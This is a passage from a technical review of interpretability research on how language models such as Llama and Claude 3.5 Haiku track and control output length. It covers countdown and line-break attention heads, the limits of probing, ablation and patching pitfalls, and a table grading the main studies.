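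The measurements in Llama resemble the clock. Dunefsky and colleagues averaged the keys for each target length and the queries for each position, subtracted the overall averages, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. In heads 24 and 30, similarity was highest roughly where position and target were equal. In head 28, it was highest where the position was below the target, so this head responds earlier than the other two. Plotting the vectors along the three directions in which they varied most showed the same alignment. Cosine similarity leaves out the sizes of the vectors and competition from other tokens, both of which affect how much attention the target gets.

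### Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues had already found the same arrangement in another company's model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a different task and with a different unit of length. They gave the model prose wrapped to a fixed width and studied how it predicts the next line break. The prompt never states the width, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines. In one example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The word "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, so it fits, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line first.

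A linear probe on Claude's residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. But when the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. The model stores the width of the previous lines at the line-break tokens, on a separate but similar curve.

Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads align the vectors for counts with those for line widths. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between a count vector and a width vector is at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices transform the vectors, the similarity of the best-matching pairs is almost 1. The transformation also shifts the best match for each count to a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the previous line break just before the line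 is full.

As in Llama, several heads with different offsets share the work. One boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Two others change most between 10 and 20 characters and between 5 and 15, and the sum of all three distinguishes every value in the range. Later layers combine this estimate with the length of the word the model expects to write next. They keep the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Applied to real text, the boundary derived from average activations had an AUC of 0.91. (An AUC of 0.5 would be chance and 1 perfect.)

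The causal evidence is stronger here than for most length units. When the researchers removed the character-count dimensions at an early layer, Claude's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size. They then replaced the count at the end of the aluminum line with the average activation for other counts. Changing six dimensions was enough to change whether Claude broke the line. Both tests gave similar results on the two dimensions that represent the number of characters remaining.

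### How Claude obtains the count

Claude builds the count from attention, much as in the marker example in the section on the elapsed count, where the weight on one fixed token showed how many tokens followed it. Here the marker is the previous line break, which one head in the model's first layer attends to for about four tokens before spreading its attention over recent tokens. While the line break gets all the attention, the line must be short, and the head's output points towards counts of 5 to 20 characters. Once the line break gets none, the output points towards about 40. The head then adjusts this estimate for whether recent tokens are longer or shorter than average.

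Other heads switch over at different distances, and together they cover the whole line. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Many heads therefore produce the count jointly, much as Moon and colleagues' elapsed count was spread over many coordinates.

Gurnee and colleagues used this account to predict an error. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of any line, drew the heads' attention away from the line breaks and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect, and those with the strongest effects tended to be code symbols or separators. Because this test edits the text rather than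 the activations, it avoids the concern that an artificial activation caused the result.

Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that the two models share a mechanism. The stronger evidence is that heads in both models align a curve for position with a curve for the target, using several offsets. Both models also show ringing, in which similarity falls as two lengths move apart and then rises slightly again. This is weaker evidence, because Gurnee and colleagues showed that ringing appears whenever many ordered values are packed into a few dimensions, even in a simulation of points that attract their neighbours and repel the rest. Any compact code for length might therefore show it.

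### The character count in open models

Other groups have looked for the counting curve in open-weight models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that linear probes for the character count reached a peak $R^2$ of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. GPT-2 models also did worse at predicting line breaks. They got 12 to 20% right, while Pythia-410m, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2, got 64% right. T-Tech suggests that exposure to formatted text in training matters more than size.

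T-Tech wrapped every document to 150 characters, so after 60 characters a line always has 90 left. A probe trained on such text can't distinguish the count so far from the count remaining. The same problem arises when all answers have equal length. *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2026) avoids this by using 28 line widths. It reproduces the structure in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B and treats it as a surface with two coordinates, character position and line width.

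In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B needs its counting curve to place line breaks. Removing the curve's three main dimensions at layer 5 sharply increased the model's line-break errors at every line width they tested. Removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

A cleaner count alone did not help much, however. The original model missed the right place for a line break by 13.5 characters on average, and fine-tuning on line breaks reduced this to 4.6. When Todd and colleagues copied just the fine-tuned model's counting curve into the original, the error fell only to 12.9. The model needs the count, but most of its errors must come from elsewhere, perhaps from estimating the line width or comparing the count with it.

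### The missing test of the countdown heads

In Llama-3.1-70B, patching shows that the target length at the "-word" token affects where the sentence ends. The three countdown heads were chosen for the size of their outputs, and the match between their keys and queries explains why those outputs grow. Neither finding shows how much these heads affect where the sentence ends. Ablating them would test this directly, but the evidence does not yet include that experiment.

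Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows that such a test can easily go wrong by zeroing values in the wrong place. An attention block's output matrix mixes all its heads, so zeroing a slice of the block's output removes part of every head's contribution. The correct method zeroes one head's output before it reaches that matrix. In GPT-2 small, the head effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

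Huang also recommends measuring log-probability, because accuracy can stay the same while the model becomes much less certain. For the countdown heads, researchers could record the log-probability of the final word at the target position and the positions just before it. They would also use separate test prompts and random controls, as in the protocol for scaling units, but here each control would be a random set of three heads from layer 18. If the countdown heads matter, removing them should reduce the difference in log-probability between the target position and the earlier ones.

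Removing a whole head may also remove its other functions. A narrower test would block only the attention from the sentence to the "-word" token in these three heads. If the sentences still ended at the target length, other heads in layer 18 or earlier would also have to be passing on that length.

### Answers without a target

All these tasks have a definite end that the prompt states or a pattern implies. Most answers have no such endpoint. For example, a model explaining how vaccines work has no number to store as the key that the comparison in layer 18 needs. The probes for open-ended answers can predict how many tokens remain, but they could do so from the topic and the unfinished text, even if the model keeps no countdown.

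The countdown may also cover too short a range. Dunefsky and colleagues found most of their examples with a probe for two words before the end, and the probes for Claude's boundary heads covered fewer than 40 remaining characters. A maths solution of 230 tokens would need a signal with a much longer range.

*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) compared estimated with actual lengths for two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that the models' own estimates got worse as the text got longer. The Llama model estimated word counts much better than token counts, and it also followed word limits better than token limits. That would make sense if models learn to count the units people ask for, but the comparison measures only behaviour.

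Researchers could look for a countdown in open-ended answers by reading the layer 18 probe over the last twenty words of each answer. Because the probe was built from the ends of sentences, they would need to compare these readings with those from the twenty words before full stops in the middle of the answer. If the readings rose equally in both places, the probe would be tracking the end of the sentence rather than the end of the answer.

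## What evidence about a single unit can and cannot show

During the countdown, Llama-3.1-70B probably keeps some length information that it no longer uses. Swaps at the "-word" token have almost no effect after layer 18. But each block only adds to the residual stream, so the target length may well remain at that token in later layers, where a probe could still read it. Dunefsky and colleagues presume that any length information left there has no causal role. Someone who probed only layer 30 might find a length representation, but would be wrong to infer that it helps to end the sentence.

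### A readable count may go unused

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains why a probe's score describes the information in a model's activations but cannot show whether later layers use it. Researchers train the probe after freezing the language model, and the training does not take the model's own predictions into account.

Probes can find properties that a model had no reason to learn. Belinkov cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's activations.

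Evidence is mixed on how often models use the information that probes find. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's activations using a probe for whether the subject was singular or plural, and the model did better on sentences that test subject–verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not always hurt performance much. Lovering and colleagues, however, found that models tend to rely more on properties that are easier to extract. A high probe score is therefore a reason to test whether the model uses a unit, but it does not show that the model does.

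Elazar's method would suit the elapsed count. It trains a linear probe with weights $w$, then subtracts from each activation its part along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

With $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (3, 4)$, the values in the steering example, the reading is 13. Subtracting 13/25 of $w$ from $h$ leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose reading is 0. The investigator then trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the subtraction until no linear probe can beat a constant guess. If removing these directions changes the probability of EOS on a fixed text much more than removing the same number of random directions, the model uses something in the removed directions.

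For the remaining count, patching would keep the activations closer to normal. For example, two unfinished answers might both have just completed a sentence at token 40, so that EOS is a plausible next token in each, but the Remaining Count Probe predicts 2 more tokens for the first and 120 for the second. The investigator would swap only the part of the activations along the probe's direction. If the model uses this estimate, the probability of EOS should fall in the first answer and rise in the second.

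The jump at "Wait" shows only that the estimate responds to the text, although Merzouk and colleagues consider it the closest existing test of whether the model uses the estimate. The swap would test whether changing the estimate changes the text.

Researchers have already learned more about target lengths by patching. Dunefsky and colleagues gave Llama two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and let it predict where a third would end. They replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length, almost as if the shorter strings had been in its prompt. This is strong evidence that the model uses the length stored at those marks. But the swap replaced all the activations there, so it doesn't identify a unit that stores the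 length.

### When a unit has more than one meaning

To call a unit "the length unit" is to assume that it tracks length and little else. Suppose two units depend both on the elapsed count $t$ and on whether the model is writing inside a quotation, where $q$ is 1 inside and 0 outside:

$$u = 0.02t + 0.5q, \qquad v = 0.02t - 0.5q.$$

| Position | $u$ | $v$ | $u + v$ | $u - v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
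| Token 10, no quotation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Token 10, in a quotation | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Token 35, no quotation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 |

On text without quotations, each unit predicts the elapsed count perfectly. In text with quotations, $u$ could be 0.7 at token 10 or at token 35. Later layers can still separate the two features, because $u + v$ depends only on the count and $u - v$ only on the quotation.

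Scaling one unit changes both features. Doubling $u$ at token 10 outside a quotation changes the pair from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2). The sum now corresponds to token 15, and the difference rises from 0 to 0.2, a fifth of its value inside a quotation. An experiment that measured only length would miss the change in the quotation feature.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has coordinates. The network can do this by giving features directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. A vector with 5,120 coordinates has room for many such directions, since the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{5120}$, or 0.014. Each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others, but this does little harm if most features are absent most of the time.

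The elapsed count is a poor candidate for this kind of sharing because it is present at every token and would constantly disturb the other features. This is a reason to expect a model to keep some dimensions mostly for length, but not to expect those dimensions to line up with single coordinates.

Moon and colleagues describe length as partly disentangled from meaning because scaling their units changed the length of the summaries but left them informative. But unit 371, the best in the original model, has an $R^2$ of only 0.38. If the relation were linear, the elapsed count would explain 38% of the unit's variance, leaving 62% to other causes.

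An investigator could identify some of those causes by comparing varied passages at the same elapsed count and looking for what the text has in common when the unit's activation is high. *From Outcome to Representation* does a related check, comparing how often its reasoning features are active in reasoning and in other kinds of text.

### How special a coordinate is

Training can give a single coordinate of the attention output, such as unit 371, a special status that the architecture does not (see the first section). This is because Adam, the usual training method, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's own gradient, which depends on the choice of axes.

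Suppose the gradient for two weights is always (3, 4). Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to (3, 4), while Adam moves both by about the same amount, along (1, 1). If the axes were rotated so that the gradient became (5, 0), Adam would move along the first new axis, which is the direction (3, 4) in the old coordinates. Adam's updates therefore depend on the choice of axes, so training can favour some coordinates over others.

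One sign of this in trained transformers is that a few coordinates often have values far larger than the rest. A random rotation would remove that pattern. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, it would turn a single value of 100 into thousands of values of about 1.6.

The fact that units 371, 2,741 and 1,380 reappear after fine-tuning is weaker evidence. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so directions unrelated to any single coordinate would probably persist too. A better test would be to compare the units with randomly rotated coordinates of the same layer, as suggested in the section on ranking.

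Scaling a very large coordinate is also risky, whatever it encodes. If one coordinate of the residual stream is 50 and each of the other 5,119 is 0.5, the vector's norm is about 61. Each block first rescales the stream, so changing one coordinate affects all the others.

| Change | New norm | Strength of the other coordinates after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 100% |
| Ordinary coordinate × 10 | 62 | 99.7% |
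| Large coordinate × 10 | 501 | 12% |
| Large coordinate set to 0 | 36 | 172% |

Even ablating the large coordinate changes everything else the next block receives. This might make answers longer or shorter, although the coordinate carries no information about length.

Some tokens also have unusual activations. Dunefsky and colleagues left out the first position of every passage when searching ordinary text, because their probes gave abnormally high readings there. An investigator who kept that position could mistake a unit that marks the start of the text for one that tracks length.

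### Many changes affect when a model stops

Output length can change even when every activation stays the same. Shi and colleagues describe translation systems that divide each candidate's score by its length, or add a bonus for each word, when choosing among candidates. In the earlier example, an empty translation had a log-probability of −9.4 and a correct 20-token one had −10.2. A bonus of 0.1 per token would raise the longer one's score to −8.2, above the empty one's, without changing how the network encodes length.

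Changes to activations can also affect length through the content of the answer. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, looked for directions related to empathy in three chat models. The "Recognition" direction is the difference between the model's average activations for conversations in which a counsellor shows an understanding of someone's experience and for conversations in which the counsellor does not. Jisun removed this direction from Google's Gemma-2-9B at every layer and token while the model answered 50 prompts, and did the same with five random directions.

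Answers averaged 65.9 words with the Recognition direction removed and 100.2 words with the random directions removed. Jisun chose Recognition for empathy, but judged only by word counts, it would look like a length direction and would pass the usual comparison with random directions. Removing it may shorten answers because a reply that shows understanding has to describe the other person's situation.

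The strongest reason to doubt that a change in length shows that a direction encodes length is that directions for other properties may change length too. Random directions are a weak control because most of them don't represent any particular property. Researchers should also compare a proposed length direction with directions for properties such as empathy, formality or the use of lists. If several of these shorten answers as much as the proposed direction does, the effect is not specific to length.

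The number of control directions also limits the strength of the evidence. A direction with no special effect would have a one-in-six chance of shortening answers more than all five random ones. Testing more prompts makes each average more precise but does not change those odds. Jisun notes the same limit in a steering test with 12 random directions, where the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or 0.077.

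Controls also have to match in size. In a separate test, Jisun added the directions to the activations instead of removing them, and measured how similar the new text was to the original, where 1 means the same. The random vectors at first seemed to change the text little, with similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, but they were smaller than the empathy vectors. At equal size, the similarities were as follows:

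| Model | Recognition direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Most of the rewriting therefore came from the size of the push, but some effects did depend on its direction. A second empathy direction, for emotional warmth, raised Qwen's warmth score by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with an average of 0.016 for random directions of the same size.

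Jisun also had to separate length from content, but to measure a change in content rather than length. Removing Recognition lowered GPT-4o's score for understanding by 0.40 on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o gave about 0.0067 points more for each extra word, so 34 fewer words could account for 0.23 of the drop. After Jisun also compared answers to the same prompt, the remaining drop of 0.13 was not statistically significant. A classifier that reads only the first 64 tokens still found a drop after the same adjustments. A length study needs the reverse check, which holds the text so far fixed and tests whether the model becomes more likely to stop.

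Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, report a much clearer contrast with random units, though for grammar instead of length. They disabled 5,228 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3-8B (1.1% of the total) all at once, selected for their contribution to predicting nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. This changed the next word's part of speech in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% when they disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer.

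The gap shows that the selected neurons matter far more to the prediction than typical neurons do, but not that they matter only to grammar. Saki Norouzi and colleagues chose neurons with a large influence on the predicted word, and disabling such neurons could change many of the word's properties. They also disabled the neurons for all four categories together, so the result doesn't show whether the verb neurons affect verbs more than nouns. A length study with an equally large gap would also need to check whether disabling the units changes other properties of the output, such as its topic or grammar.

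### When ablation changes nothing

If ablating a unit leaves output length unchanged, the unit may be irrelevant to length, or other units may carry the same information. Later layers may also change their output to compensate for the ablation, which interpretability researchers call compensation or self-repair.

Suppose the score for EOS is a sum of contributions. A length unit adds 2 and the rest of the early network adds 1, for a total of 3. A later block then adds half the difference between 5 and that total. In an ordinary run, the block adds 1, and the score is 4.

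| Run | Length unit | Other early parts | Later block | EOS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Unit ablated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unit ablated, later block held fixed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ablating the unit lowers the score by only 1, although the unit contributed 2. If the later block is held at its ordinary output, ablation lowers the score by the full 2. Plain ablation tests whether the model still works without the unit, while holding the later block fixed measures the unit's direct contribution in an ordinary run.

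The generated text can also offset an ablation's effect on length. If an ablation makes the model add an unnecessary clause, the model may still stop once it has answered the question, and the answer may be only slightly longer. Measuring the probability of EOS on a fixed text, as in the protocol for scaling units, avoids this problem.

Some null results only mean that the test was too insensitive. Jisun found that adding the Recognition direction had no measurable effect on the classifier's score for understanding. But the classifier also failed to separate 16 pairs of replies that Jisun had written to differ in understanding, so Jisun calls the effect "unmeasurable" rather than absent.

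Answer length varies a lot from one sample to the next. Merzouk and colleagues found that Llama's answers to the same maths problem typically differ from their median by 30 to 35 tokens. If the lengths are roughly bell-shaped, their standard deviation is about 40 tokens, and the difference between two independent answers has a standard deviation of about 57. With 100 problems, each answered once with the unit intact and once with it ablated, the average difference would have a standard error of 5.7 tokens, so a real effect of 5 tokens would probably go unnoticed. With all 1,319 test problems, the standard error would be 1.6 tokens, small enough to detect an effect of that size.

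Small studies can also exaggerate effects. When Jisun increased one ablation test from 15 to 50 prompts, the drop in GPT-4o's score shrank from 0.53 to 0.40. In another case, an effect of 1.38 with 8 prompts fell to 0.62 with 50 and was no longer significant.

### Narrow datasets and misleading patches

A unit can seem to have a simple meaning because the investigator looked at only one kind of text. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described this as an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. Jisun points out that it affects directions as well as single neurons. Belinkov warns that researchers have rarely studied how the dataset affects a probe's results.

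The summaries used by Moon and colleagues could produce such an illusion. The model shortens a sentence by deleting words and mostly keeps the remaining words in order, so the model's place in the source sentence advances with the elapsed count. At the average compression ratio of 0.45, the ninth token of a summary corresponds to roughly the twentieth token of the source. A unit that tracked the place in the source would therefore predict the elapsed count well.

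Such a unit would have nothing to track in open-ended text, which has no source sentence. Moon and colleagues partly address this by showing that scaling the same units changed the length of story endings. But they did not report the units' $R^2$ on stories, so the units may affect length there without tracking the count.

A study can correct its probe for a rival explanation and still leave that explanation in its intervention. Jisun estimated how well wording alone could separate high- from low-empathy text, subtracted wording's contribution from the probe's readings, and found that the two groups still differed. But the steering vector was the original difference between averages, which still included any effect of wording. A length study could make the same mistake if it showed that a probe predicts more than the text does, then steered with the uncorrected direction.

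Patching only part of an activation can create another illusion. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks length, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the EOS score, but it is 0 in every ordinary run. The activation is (2, 0) when the answer is about to end and (0, 0) otherwise.

An investigator patches from (2, 0) into (0, 0) along the direction (1, 1). The component of (2, 0) along this direction is (1, 1), so the patch changes (0, 0) to (1, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, which it never is in ordinary use, and EOS becomes more likely. The direction tracks length and patching along it changes length, but the model uses neither coordinate to decide when to stop. Copying the whole activation would give (2, 0) and have no effect, which would expose the error.

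Methods that search for the direction that changes the output most are especially prone to this error. Taking the difference between average activations is safer here because it gives the direction (1, 0), which leaves out the second coordinate. Integrated Policy Gradient, the method in *From Outcome to Representation*, also avoids this particular error because it multiplies a unit's estimated influence by its actual value, so the second coordinate scores 0. The patches by Dunefsky and colleagues avoid it too, because they copied whole activations.

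### How the main studies compare

The table grades the evidence from the five main studies on the three claims from the first section (readability, effect and ordinary use), and on specificity and generality. Specificity is whether comparable changes elsewhere leave length unchanged, and generality is how far the findings extend to other tasks and models.

The grades apply only to evidence about length. The evidence from Dunefsky and colleagues is strongest for the stored target length. The three countdown heads would get a lower grade for effect and ordinary use, because no one has ablated them.

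| Study | Readability | Effect | Specificity | Ordinary use | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (2016) | Strong: single units track length closely | Not tested | Not tested | Weak: the copying network's errors fit a counter | Moderate: copying and translation, LSTMs only |
| Moon and colleagues | Strong for whole vectors, weak for single units | Moderate: longer and shorter summaries, some broken text | Weak: low-ranked controls, sizes apparently unmatched | Not tested | Moderate: three tasks, but few models without fine-tuning |
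| *From Outcome to Representation* | Not tested | Moderate: gradual shortening | Weak: accuracy held, no random control for length | Not tested | Weak: one model and one dataset |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Moderate: usually better than a countdown | Moderate: steady at one layer of three | Not tested: no random directions | Not tested | Moderate for reading, weak for steering |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | Moderate: clear signal, no prediction error reported | Strong for the stored target length | Moderate: swaps between closely matched prompts | Strong for the stored target length | Moderate: many tasks in one model, similar geometry in Claude |
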